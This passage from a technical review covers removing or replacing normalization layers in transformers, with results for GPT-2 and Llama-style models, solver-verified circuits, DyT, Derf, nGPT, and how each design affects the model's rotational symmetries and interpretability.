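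For other questions, researchers can find a mechanism in the model without LayerNorm and then test it in the original, for instance by removing the same attention heads from both. Running the same test on the control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, shows whether a difference comes from fine-tuning or from removing LayerNorm. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings transfer in general. But his main goal is to understand at least one capable language model completely, and a model without LayerNorm serves that purpose even if its mechanisms differ from GPT-2's.

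The clearest practical benefit of removing normalization is that direct logit attribution becomes exact. Indirect effects remain as hard to trace as before, because attention and the MLPs are still nonlinear.

### Gated removal with the final normalization kept

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out all the chosen layers together. For RMSNorm, their replacement is

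T(x) = α · g ⊙ x / RMS(x) + (1 − α) · c · h ⊙ x

The gate α starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls smoothly to 0. At 0, only a fixed scale for each coordinate remains, and the next weight matrix can absorb it. The second set of gains, h, starts as a copy of g, and both remain trainable.

Before the gate begins to close, the method sets c to make the two terms as similar as possible in squared error. If all gains are equal, this gives

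c = average of RMS(x) / average of RMS(x)²

which is the inverse of the usual RMS if that value hardly varies. Long vectors make c smaller because they have a large influence on the squared error.

Kanavalau and colleagues usually keep the final normalization because it prevents the model from lowering its training loss just by lengthening the last stream vector. With this normalization, the logits don't depend on that vector's length. Suppose the normalization is removed and two tokens have logits 2 and 0. If the first is correct, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the stream vector gives logits of 4 and 0 and a loss of 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about which token comes next.

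More generally, let p be the probability of the correct token, and suppose that its logit exceeds every other by at least m > 0. Without the final normalization, the gradient of the loss satisfies

x · ∇loss ≤ −(1 − p) · m

The right side is negative, so gradient descent on x makes it longer. Kanavalau and colleagues call the resulting growth logit chasing and observed it in models trained without a final normalization. The final normalization stops the logits from growing this way, but they can still grow if the unembedding weights become larger.

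To remove the final normalization as well, they penalize the squared difference between each vector's scale and a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues used an auxiliary loss whose target moves with each batch, so it discourages differences in scale between tokens but cannot stop all of their vectors from growing together.

The method also works during training from scratch, at least for small models. Kanavalau and colleagues trained RMSNorm transformers with 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. Removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by about 1.5% in the three smaller sizes and by 0.7% in the largest. Removing every normalization raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, after they excluded one unusually bad run out of six at one size. On one H100 GPU, the 30-million-parameter model generated text 10% to 14% faster without its internal normalizations, and 15% to 18% faster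 once they had also merged the fixed scales into neighboring weights.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models and compared them with those of Baroni and colleagues. The table gives losses on the unfiltered Pile.

| Model | Control with LayerNorm | Removed one at a time | Gated, final LayerNorm kept | Gated, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.838 | 2.833 |
| Medium | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.594 | 2.625 |
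| Large | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.786 | 2.654 |
| XL | 2.467 | 130.220 | 2.530 | 2.650 |

The extreme failure of GPT-2 XL did not recur, even without the final normalization. Removing normalization therefore does not always cause the failure, although other texts might still trigger it. The fixed target may have helped, but the two methods also differ in their schedules and in how they set the scales. On OpenWebText, the gated versions of XL had slightly higher losses (2.514 and 2.531) than the earlier version (2.505).

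Keeping the final normalization should also let confidence neurons keep working, since they act through its divisor, but Kanavalau and colleagues did not test this. Direct logit attribution would remain approximate in such a model.

### Making circuits checkable by a solver

Removing normalization can also help with formal proofs about a network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used a solver, which either proves a statement for every case in a defined range or returns a counterexample. Solvers work best with linear formulas and simple case distinctions, and LayerNorm's square root and division make the formulas much harder to handle.

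Somani started with a GPT-2-sized model that already had two other changes to make it easier to verify. Its attention layers used sparsemax instead of softmax, and its MLPs used LeakyReLU. Both functions are piecewise linear, and sparsemax gives many tokens an attention weight of exactly zero. He then removed all 25 LayerNorms one after another over 5,000 training steps and about 1.3 billion tokens. The loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056.

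This comparison probably understates how much removing normalization hurts the model, because the normalized model did not receive the extra 5,000 training steps, which might have improved it too. Those steps may also explain why perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 57.2 to 52.5 in the model without normalization. As expected, folding the fixed scales into the weights changed every logit by less than 0.0001.

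Without a final normalization, there is a simple formula for how far a stream vector can change before the model prefers a different token. Let m be the lead of the preferred token y over another token t. If no coordinate of the final stream vector changes by more than ε, the preference for y over t is guaranteed as long as

ε < m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. For example, a lead of 1 and a sum of 50 give a safe limit of 0.02.

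This guarantee depends on the basis in which the model is stored. The entries of the difference vector (1, 0) sum to 1. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose entries sum to 1.41. This lowers the safe limit by 29% without changing the model's function. A limit on the total length of the change would be the same after any rotation.

Removing normalization from a model with about 8,000 parameters let a solver prove that the model's decisions were robust on all inputs. Somani had first replaced LayerNorm with a piecewise-linear normalization of his own design. In one trained model with that normalization, the solver could not determine whether the decisions were robust on 64 of 128 inputs for each task.

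At GPT-2 size, removing normalization was not enough by itself, because attention still multiplies variables by each other when it computes scores from queries and keys. Somani replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs that choose tokens by identity and position, then trained only those heads' value and output matrices. The resulting circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, consists of the embedding, the first MLP, one program-controlled head and the logits.

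On 1,280 prompts, the solver proved that the circuit always chooses the right mark, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice, and that each of the circuit's three connections is necessary for half of the prompts. It also proved that changing every coordinate of the final stream vector by up to 0.01 doesn't alter the choice. The whole check took about 67 seconds.

These proofs concern a circuit that Somani built, not one that the original model is known to use. With the program-controlled heads disabled, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to do the task. A counterexample outside those prompts shows that the result does not hold for all text. In a similar task with brackets, the only circuit that was exact on new prompts kept all 144 attention heads.

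### Larger and newer models

Nobody seems to have published work on removing normalization from a pretrained language model that is larger than GPT-2 XL or from a newer family such as Llama. Baroni and colleagues list newer models as future work. Kanavalau and colleagues tested newer components, including RMSNorm and rotary position embeddings, but only in models with up to 30 million parameters. They warn that their experiments do not cover the large outliers of modern models.

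Those outliers could be a serious obstacle. In Llama models, massive activations make a few residual stream vectors far longer than the rest, so no single constant can replace the divisor for all tokens. Fine-tuning would first have to shorten these vectors, as it did in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues trained models with much smaller activations that predicted text about as well, which is encouraging, but they trained them from scratch instead of fine-tuning existing models.

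### The symmetries of a model without normalization

The effect of removal on the model's symmetries follows from a short derivation. With D for the matrix of gains and P for mean-centering, the fixed map that replaces a LayerNorm is

F(x) = DPx/s + b

A layer that reads F(x) through a matrix V with bias c therefore computes

VF(x) + c = Kx + k, with K = VDP/s and k = Vb + c

After this folding, every layer reads the stream directly through a matrix and a constant bias. The original argument about transformers without normalization therefore applies exactly to a trained language model. The output stays the same if we multiply everything that writes to the stream by any invertible matrix A and replace each reading matrix K with KA⁻¹.

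The zero point of the residual stream also becomes arbitrary, because adding a fixed vector t to every embedding and changing each reading bias from k to k − KA⁻¹t leaves the output unchanged.

Lengths and angles therefore lose the meaning that normalization gave them, and cosine similarities and principal components can differ between models with identical outputs.

The shorter first-token vectors in GPT-2 Medium are thus a property of its stored weights. If those vectors differ enough from other tokens' vectors, stretching the residual stream along one direction could make them long again, and the matrices that read from the stream could undo the stretch. Comparing their lengths with those in the original model is still informative because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and the auxiliary loss measures length in the stored basis. But a vector's length in a model without normalization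 doesn't by itself indicate how much the vector matters.

Measurements that include the weights remain meaningful because they give the same result in every version of the model. Examples are multiplying a stream vector by a reading matrix and measuring how a component changes the logits. Analysts of these models should therefore compare vectors by their effects on later layers rather than by cosine similarity.

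Removing normalization also adds no privileged axes. The residual stream can still be rotated without changing the model's function, provided the weights are adjusted to match, so the function depends on no particular choice of axes. The stored coordinates may remain statistically unusual after fine-tuning, as they can be in a model with normalization.

If only the final RMSNorm remains, the allowed changes of basis are in general still limited to rotations and a uniform scaling, as in a model that keeps all its normalization layers. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so this limit applies at every depth, including in the models from which Kanavalau and colleagues removed all the internal normalizations.

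## Replacing normalization with other operations

Replacing a trained model's normalization divisors with constants adds no privileged axes, but several substitutes proposed for training from scratch do add them. DynamicTanh and Derf apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and other designs put gains where no matrix can absorb them. In all of these designs, most rotations of the residual stream change the model's output, even if the weights are rotated to match.

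### DynamicTanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, began by plotting coordinates before and after LayerNorm. The points for a single token form a straight line, because LayerNorm divides all the token's coordinates by the same number. This number is larger for tokens with larger values, so their lines are flatter. In deeper layers, the lines for many tokens together look like an S-shaped curve, with about 99% of the points in its nearly straight middle.

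They replaced each normalization layer with a function of that shape, DynamicTanh (DyT):

DyT(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · tanh(αxᵢ) + bᵢ

Here α is a single learned number for the whole layer. It ends up close to the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so multiplying by α partly replaces dividing by the standard deviation, but α is the same for every token. The squashing by tanh is also necessary. When Zhu and colleagues kept α but removed tanh, their image classifiers diverged during training.

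In Llama models trained on 200 billion tokens, the final loss was 0.01 higher with DyT than with RMSNorm at 7 and 13 billion parameters and the same at 34 and 70 billion. At each size, the two versions had the same average score on 15 tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model ran about 8% faster with DyT. Reaching this quality required tuning the starting value of DyT's α for each size.

### Which rotations commute with tanh

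Applying tanh to each coordinate before a rotation can give a different result from applying it after. For x = (3, 4), applying tanh(0.5x) to each coordinate gives (0.91, 0.96), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (−0.04, 1.32). Rotating x first gives (−0.71, 4.95), and applying the same function to each coordinate then gives (−0.34, 0.99).

To find the rotations that do commute, suppose that tanh(αRx) = R tanh(αx) for every x. Let x have a single nonzero coordinate, xⱼ = t. Coordinate i of the equation is then

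tanh(αtRᵢⱼ) = Rᵢⱼ tanh(αt)

As t grows, the left side approaches 1, −1 or 0, depending on the sign of Rᵢⱼ, while the right side approaches Rᵢⱼ. So every entry of R is 1, −1 or 0, which makes R a signed permutation. Every signed permutation works, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Folding doesn't help. The gains and biases of DyT can move into the reading matrices as usual, but tanh stays. Suppose that the stream is Ax instead of x, for any invertible A, and that a fixed matrix C restores the old output:

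C tanh(α′Ax) = tanh(αx)

For vectors of very large norm, tanh returns approximately the sign of each coordinate. The right side then jumps only where a coordinate of x changes sign, and the left side only where a coordinate of Ax does. The jumps must occur in the same places, so each coordinate of Ax is a multiple of one coordinate of x. These multiples have the same absolute value because all coordinates share one α. A must therefore be a signed permutation, up to a uniform scaling that α can absorb.

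DyT therefore privileges the stream's basis in the same architectural sense in which ReLU privileges the neurons of an MLP. RMSNorm avoids this because its divisor includes all the coordinates. One can write it without a gain as

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = √d · xᵢ / √(xᵢ² + Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the sum of the other squared coordinates. A rotation changes xᵢ² and Sᵢ but not their total. If a constant replaces Sᵢ, the result is an S-shaped function of xᵢ alone, and the rotation symmetry is gone. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes a related function, the dynamic inverse square root unit, which treats outliers more like normalization does. It too acts on each coordinate separately.

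### Derf

*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* compared many S-shaped functions and found that the error function, erf, worked best. Its layer, Derf, computes

Derf(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · erf(αxᵢ + s) + bᵢ

where erf(z) is (2/√π) times the integral of e^(−t²) from 0 to z. Both α and the shift s are single learned numbers.

A medium-sized vision transformer reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet with Derf, 82.5% with DyT and 82.3% with LayerNorm. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a validation loss of 2.94 with either Derf or LayerNorm and 2.97 with DyT. Its loss on the training data was higher with Derf (2.970) than with LayerNorm (2.948). The paper reports the same pattern in its other models and concludes that Derf fits the training data less closely but generalizes better.

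Derf has even fewer symmetries than DyT if s isn't zero. With α = 0.5 and s = 0.1, an input of 1 gives 0.60 but an input of −1 gives −0.43, so the next matrix can't correct for flipping the sign of a single coordinate. You can still reorder the coordinates, or flip all their signs together if you also flip the sign of α. Giving each coordinate its own shift would make it possible to flip individual signs again, but in the paper's tests, Derf with separate shifts was no more accurate than with a shared one.

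### Derf and the Muon optimizer

Muon's updates commute with rotation, so it is a natural choice for anyone who wants training not to favor the stored axes. In *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?*, Abouzeid (2026) tested Muon with DyT and Derf, training Llama-style models with a billion parameters on about a billion tokens, three times for each combination. AdamW is the usual version of Adam with weight decay.

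| Layer | Loss with AdamW | Loss with Muon | Gap to RMSNorm with AdamW | Gap to RMSNorm with Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 | – | – |
| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

Muon improved the other two models considerably but made the Derf model slightly worse. Nothing crashed, and after 100 steps the gap to RMSNorm was only 0.13, so the problem could have gone unnoticed in a short trial run.

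Abouzeid attributes this to saturation. Near the end of training, an MLP weight matrix in the last layer was 2.2 times as large with Muon as with AdamW, and the inputs to erf had a standard deviation of 11.8 instead of 1.8. As a result, 83% of erf's outputs were within 0.01 of 1 or −1, compared with 10% for AdamW. RMSNorm would have divided the larger inputs by a larger number, but Derf maps inputs of 10 and 100 to almost the same output. DyT is less affected because tanh flattens more slowly than erf, reaching 0.99 at an input of 2.65 rather than 1.82. DyT's α also fell further during training, and only 27% of its outputs were saturated.

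Starting α at 0.3 instead of 0.5 lowered the Derf model's loss with Muon to 3.511, closing about 80% of the gap to RMSNorm. This supports the saturation explanation, since a smaller α keeps more inputs in the nearly straight part of the curve. Compressing the inputs so that none saturated closed only about half of the gap in a single run. Dividing most of the input by a running estimate of its typical size closed 84%. Abouzeid concludes that Derf also loses information about the size of the activations, a separate problem from saturation.

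The failure may depend more on Muon's settings than on Muon itself. In single runs, halving Muon's learning rate reduced Derf's gap from 0.95 to 0.28. The runs were also short, with about a twentieth of the usual training for a model of this size.

Saturation also affects how much the layer depends on the choice of axes. For small inputs, tanh and erf are nearly linear, so they nearly commute with every rotation. When most outputs are close to 1 or −1, the layer preserves little more than the sign of each coordinate, and a rotation can change those signs completely. A Derf model therefore depends on the axes even if its optimizer doesn't favor any.

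These results are worse for DyT than those of Zhu and colleagues, who trained on 200 times as many tokens and tuned α. Qiu and colleagues also found that DyT did much worse than RMSNorm, but that learned gates removed most of the difference. With gates on both attention and normalization, DyT had a loss of 1.969, compared with 1.951 for RMSNorm with the same gates.

### A gain before the division

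If outliers serve to raise the divisor, as Qiu and colleagues believe, a learned gain in front of the division could raise it instead. Their PreAffineRMSNorm computes

g ⊙ (λ ⊙ x) / RMS(λ ⊙ x)

where λ holds one extra gain for each coordinate. In a 24.6-billion-parameter model, this lowered the largest activation from 1,960 to 988, and no coordinate stayed large on every token. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss went from 1.957 to 1.954. The learned gains fit the hypothesis. At coordinate 1326, λ reached 7.19 while g was only 0.06, so the coordinate counted heavily in the divisor and hardly at all in the output.

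With λ = (2, 1) and g = (1, 1), normalizing (3, 4) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.28, 1.39), but rotating first gives (−0.39, 1.36). Moving λ forward into the reading matrices accounts for the numerator, but the layer still divides by RMS(λ ⊙ x) instead of RMS(x). Moving λ back into the writing matrices would mean storing the stream as λ ⊙ x, which would work if every layer's λ were a multiple of the same vector, but each layer learns its own λ.

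Two layers are enough to determine the axes. Let Λ and Λ′ be the diagonal matrices of their gains, and suppose that the stream becomes Ax and the gains become M and M′. As with ordinary RMSNorm, the new divisors must be constant multiples of the old ones, so

AᵀM²A = c²Λ² and AᵀM′²A = c′²Λ′²

Multiplying the inverse of the first equation by the second gives

A⁻¹(M⁻²M′²)A = (c′²/c²) · Λ⁻²Λ′²

The matrices in brackets and on the right are both diagonal. If the ratios λ′ᵢ/λᵢ all differ in absolute value, A can only reorder the coordinates and rescale each one. The only rotations of this kind are signed permutations.

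RMSNorm doesn't allow coordinates to be rescaled separately, but with a λ for each coordinate, one can multiply coordinate 1326 of the stream by 7 and divide its λ by 7 in every layer without changing the outputs. The size of the largest activation therefore depends partly on how the model is stored, and a smaller one doesn't guarantee that the model is easier to compress. With weights and activations in four bits, the PreAffine version of the large model lost an average of 2.76 points across 11 benchmarks, while the version with ordinary RMSNorm lost 1.50.

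Qiu and colleagues' gated normalization multiplies each normalized coordinate by its own computed factor, so it also rules out general rotations. Their variant with a single factor for the whole vector allows any rotation, because the small network that computes the factor first multiplies the vector by a matrix, which can absorb the rotation.

### Keeping the stream on a sphere

Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, took normalization further. Their model scales every stream vector to length 1 after each layer, and after each training step it does the same to the weight vectors that the stream is compared with or built from. A layer moves the stream x part of the way toward its own normalized output a:

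x ← Norm(x + η ⊙ (a − x))

Norm only divides a vector by its length and has no gain. A model with a billion parameters took 20,000 steps to reach the loss that an ordinary transformer reached in 200,000, although each of its steps took 80% longer.

Rotation preserves the unit length of nGPT's stream and weight vectors. But the step size η is a learned vector with one number for each coordinate, so it restricts rotations just as unfolded gains do. A rotation can mix two coordinates only if they have equal step sizes in every layer. Folding can't remove η, because it also multiplies x itself, which is added to the sum without passing through a matrix. nGPT's other learned scales act on queries, keys, neurons and logits, so they don't restrict rotations of the stream. A single step size per layer would allow all rotations.

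In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) kept the per-coordinate step sizes in a larger, 30-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Mamba-2 layers. The model needed about half as many training tokens as an unnormalized model to reach the same loss. They also changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule and did not test each change separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping vectors on the sphere.

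Another recent design shows that per-coordinate parameters aren't necessary. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) store the stream's direction and length separately. They remove the part of each layer's output parallel to the stream and scale the rest by a learned per-layer number and a factor computed from dot products with the stream. These steps commute with rotation, provided the learned vectors in the dot products rotate too. The design also subtracts the mean from each layer's output, but the matrices that write to the stream can absorb that step. They report fewer outliers in the stream and lower training losses than ordinary transformers, with larger gains in deeper models.

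### Testing whether features line up with the new axes

Privileged axes don't guarantee one feature per coordinate. Studies of DyT and Derf have mostly reported losses, speed, saturation and activation size, not whether features align with the axes. Small activations, such as the maximum of 73 in the DyT model that Qiu and colleagues trained, don't show this either, because features of moderate size could lie along the axes or at any angle to them.

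*SCALAR* (2025), a study of how features interact in small language models, used DyT because each output coordinate depends on only one input coordinate, which makes it easier to compute the Jacobian of an MLP block together with its normalization. The study gives each coordinate its own α, which allows coordinates to be rescaled separately but permits no further rotations.

DyT also changes how attribution works. Removing the component (0, 4) from the stream (3, 4) keeps the first coordinate of tanh(0.5x) at 0.91, but raises the first coordinate of RMSNorm's output. However, to get contributions that add up under DyT, an analyst must freeze a separate factor tanh(αxᵢ)/xᵢ for each coordinate, instead of one divisor for the whole vector.

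A direct test of alignment would compare two models that differ only in this layer, one with DyT and one with RMSNorm, both with scalar gains. Muon would train all the matrices, including the embeddings, because Adam would favor the axes in both models. The test would then measure kurtosis in the residual stream, which is about 3 for random axes. Values above or below 3 would both be evidence of alignment, since a vector with equal numbers of 1s and −1s as coordinates has a kurtosis of 1.

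The second step would be to train sparse autoencoders on both models' streams and measure how much of each dictionary direction's squared length lies on its largest coordinate. This share is 100% for a direction along an axis and typically less than 1% for a random direction at width 2,048. Because the autoencoders' own training could favor the axes, the researcher should train them on randomly rotated stream vectors and rotate the learned directions back before measuring them. If the share were clearly higher with DyT than with RMSNorm, the squashing function would be the likely cause.
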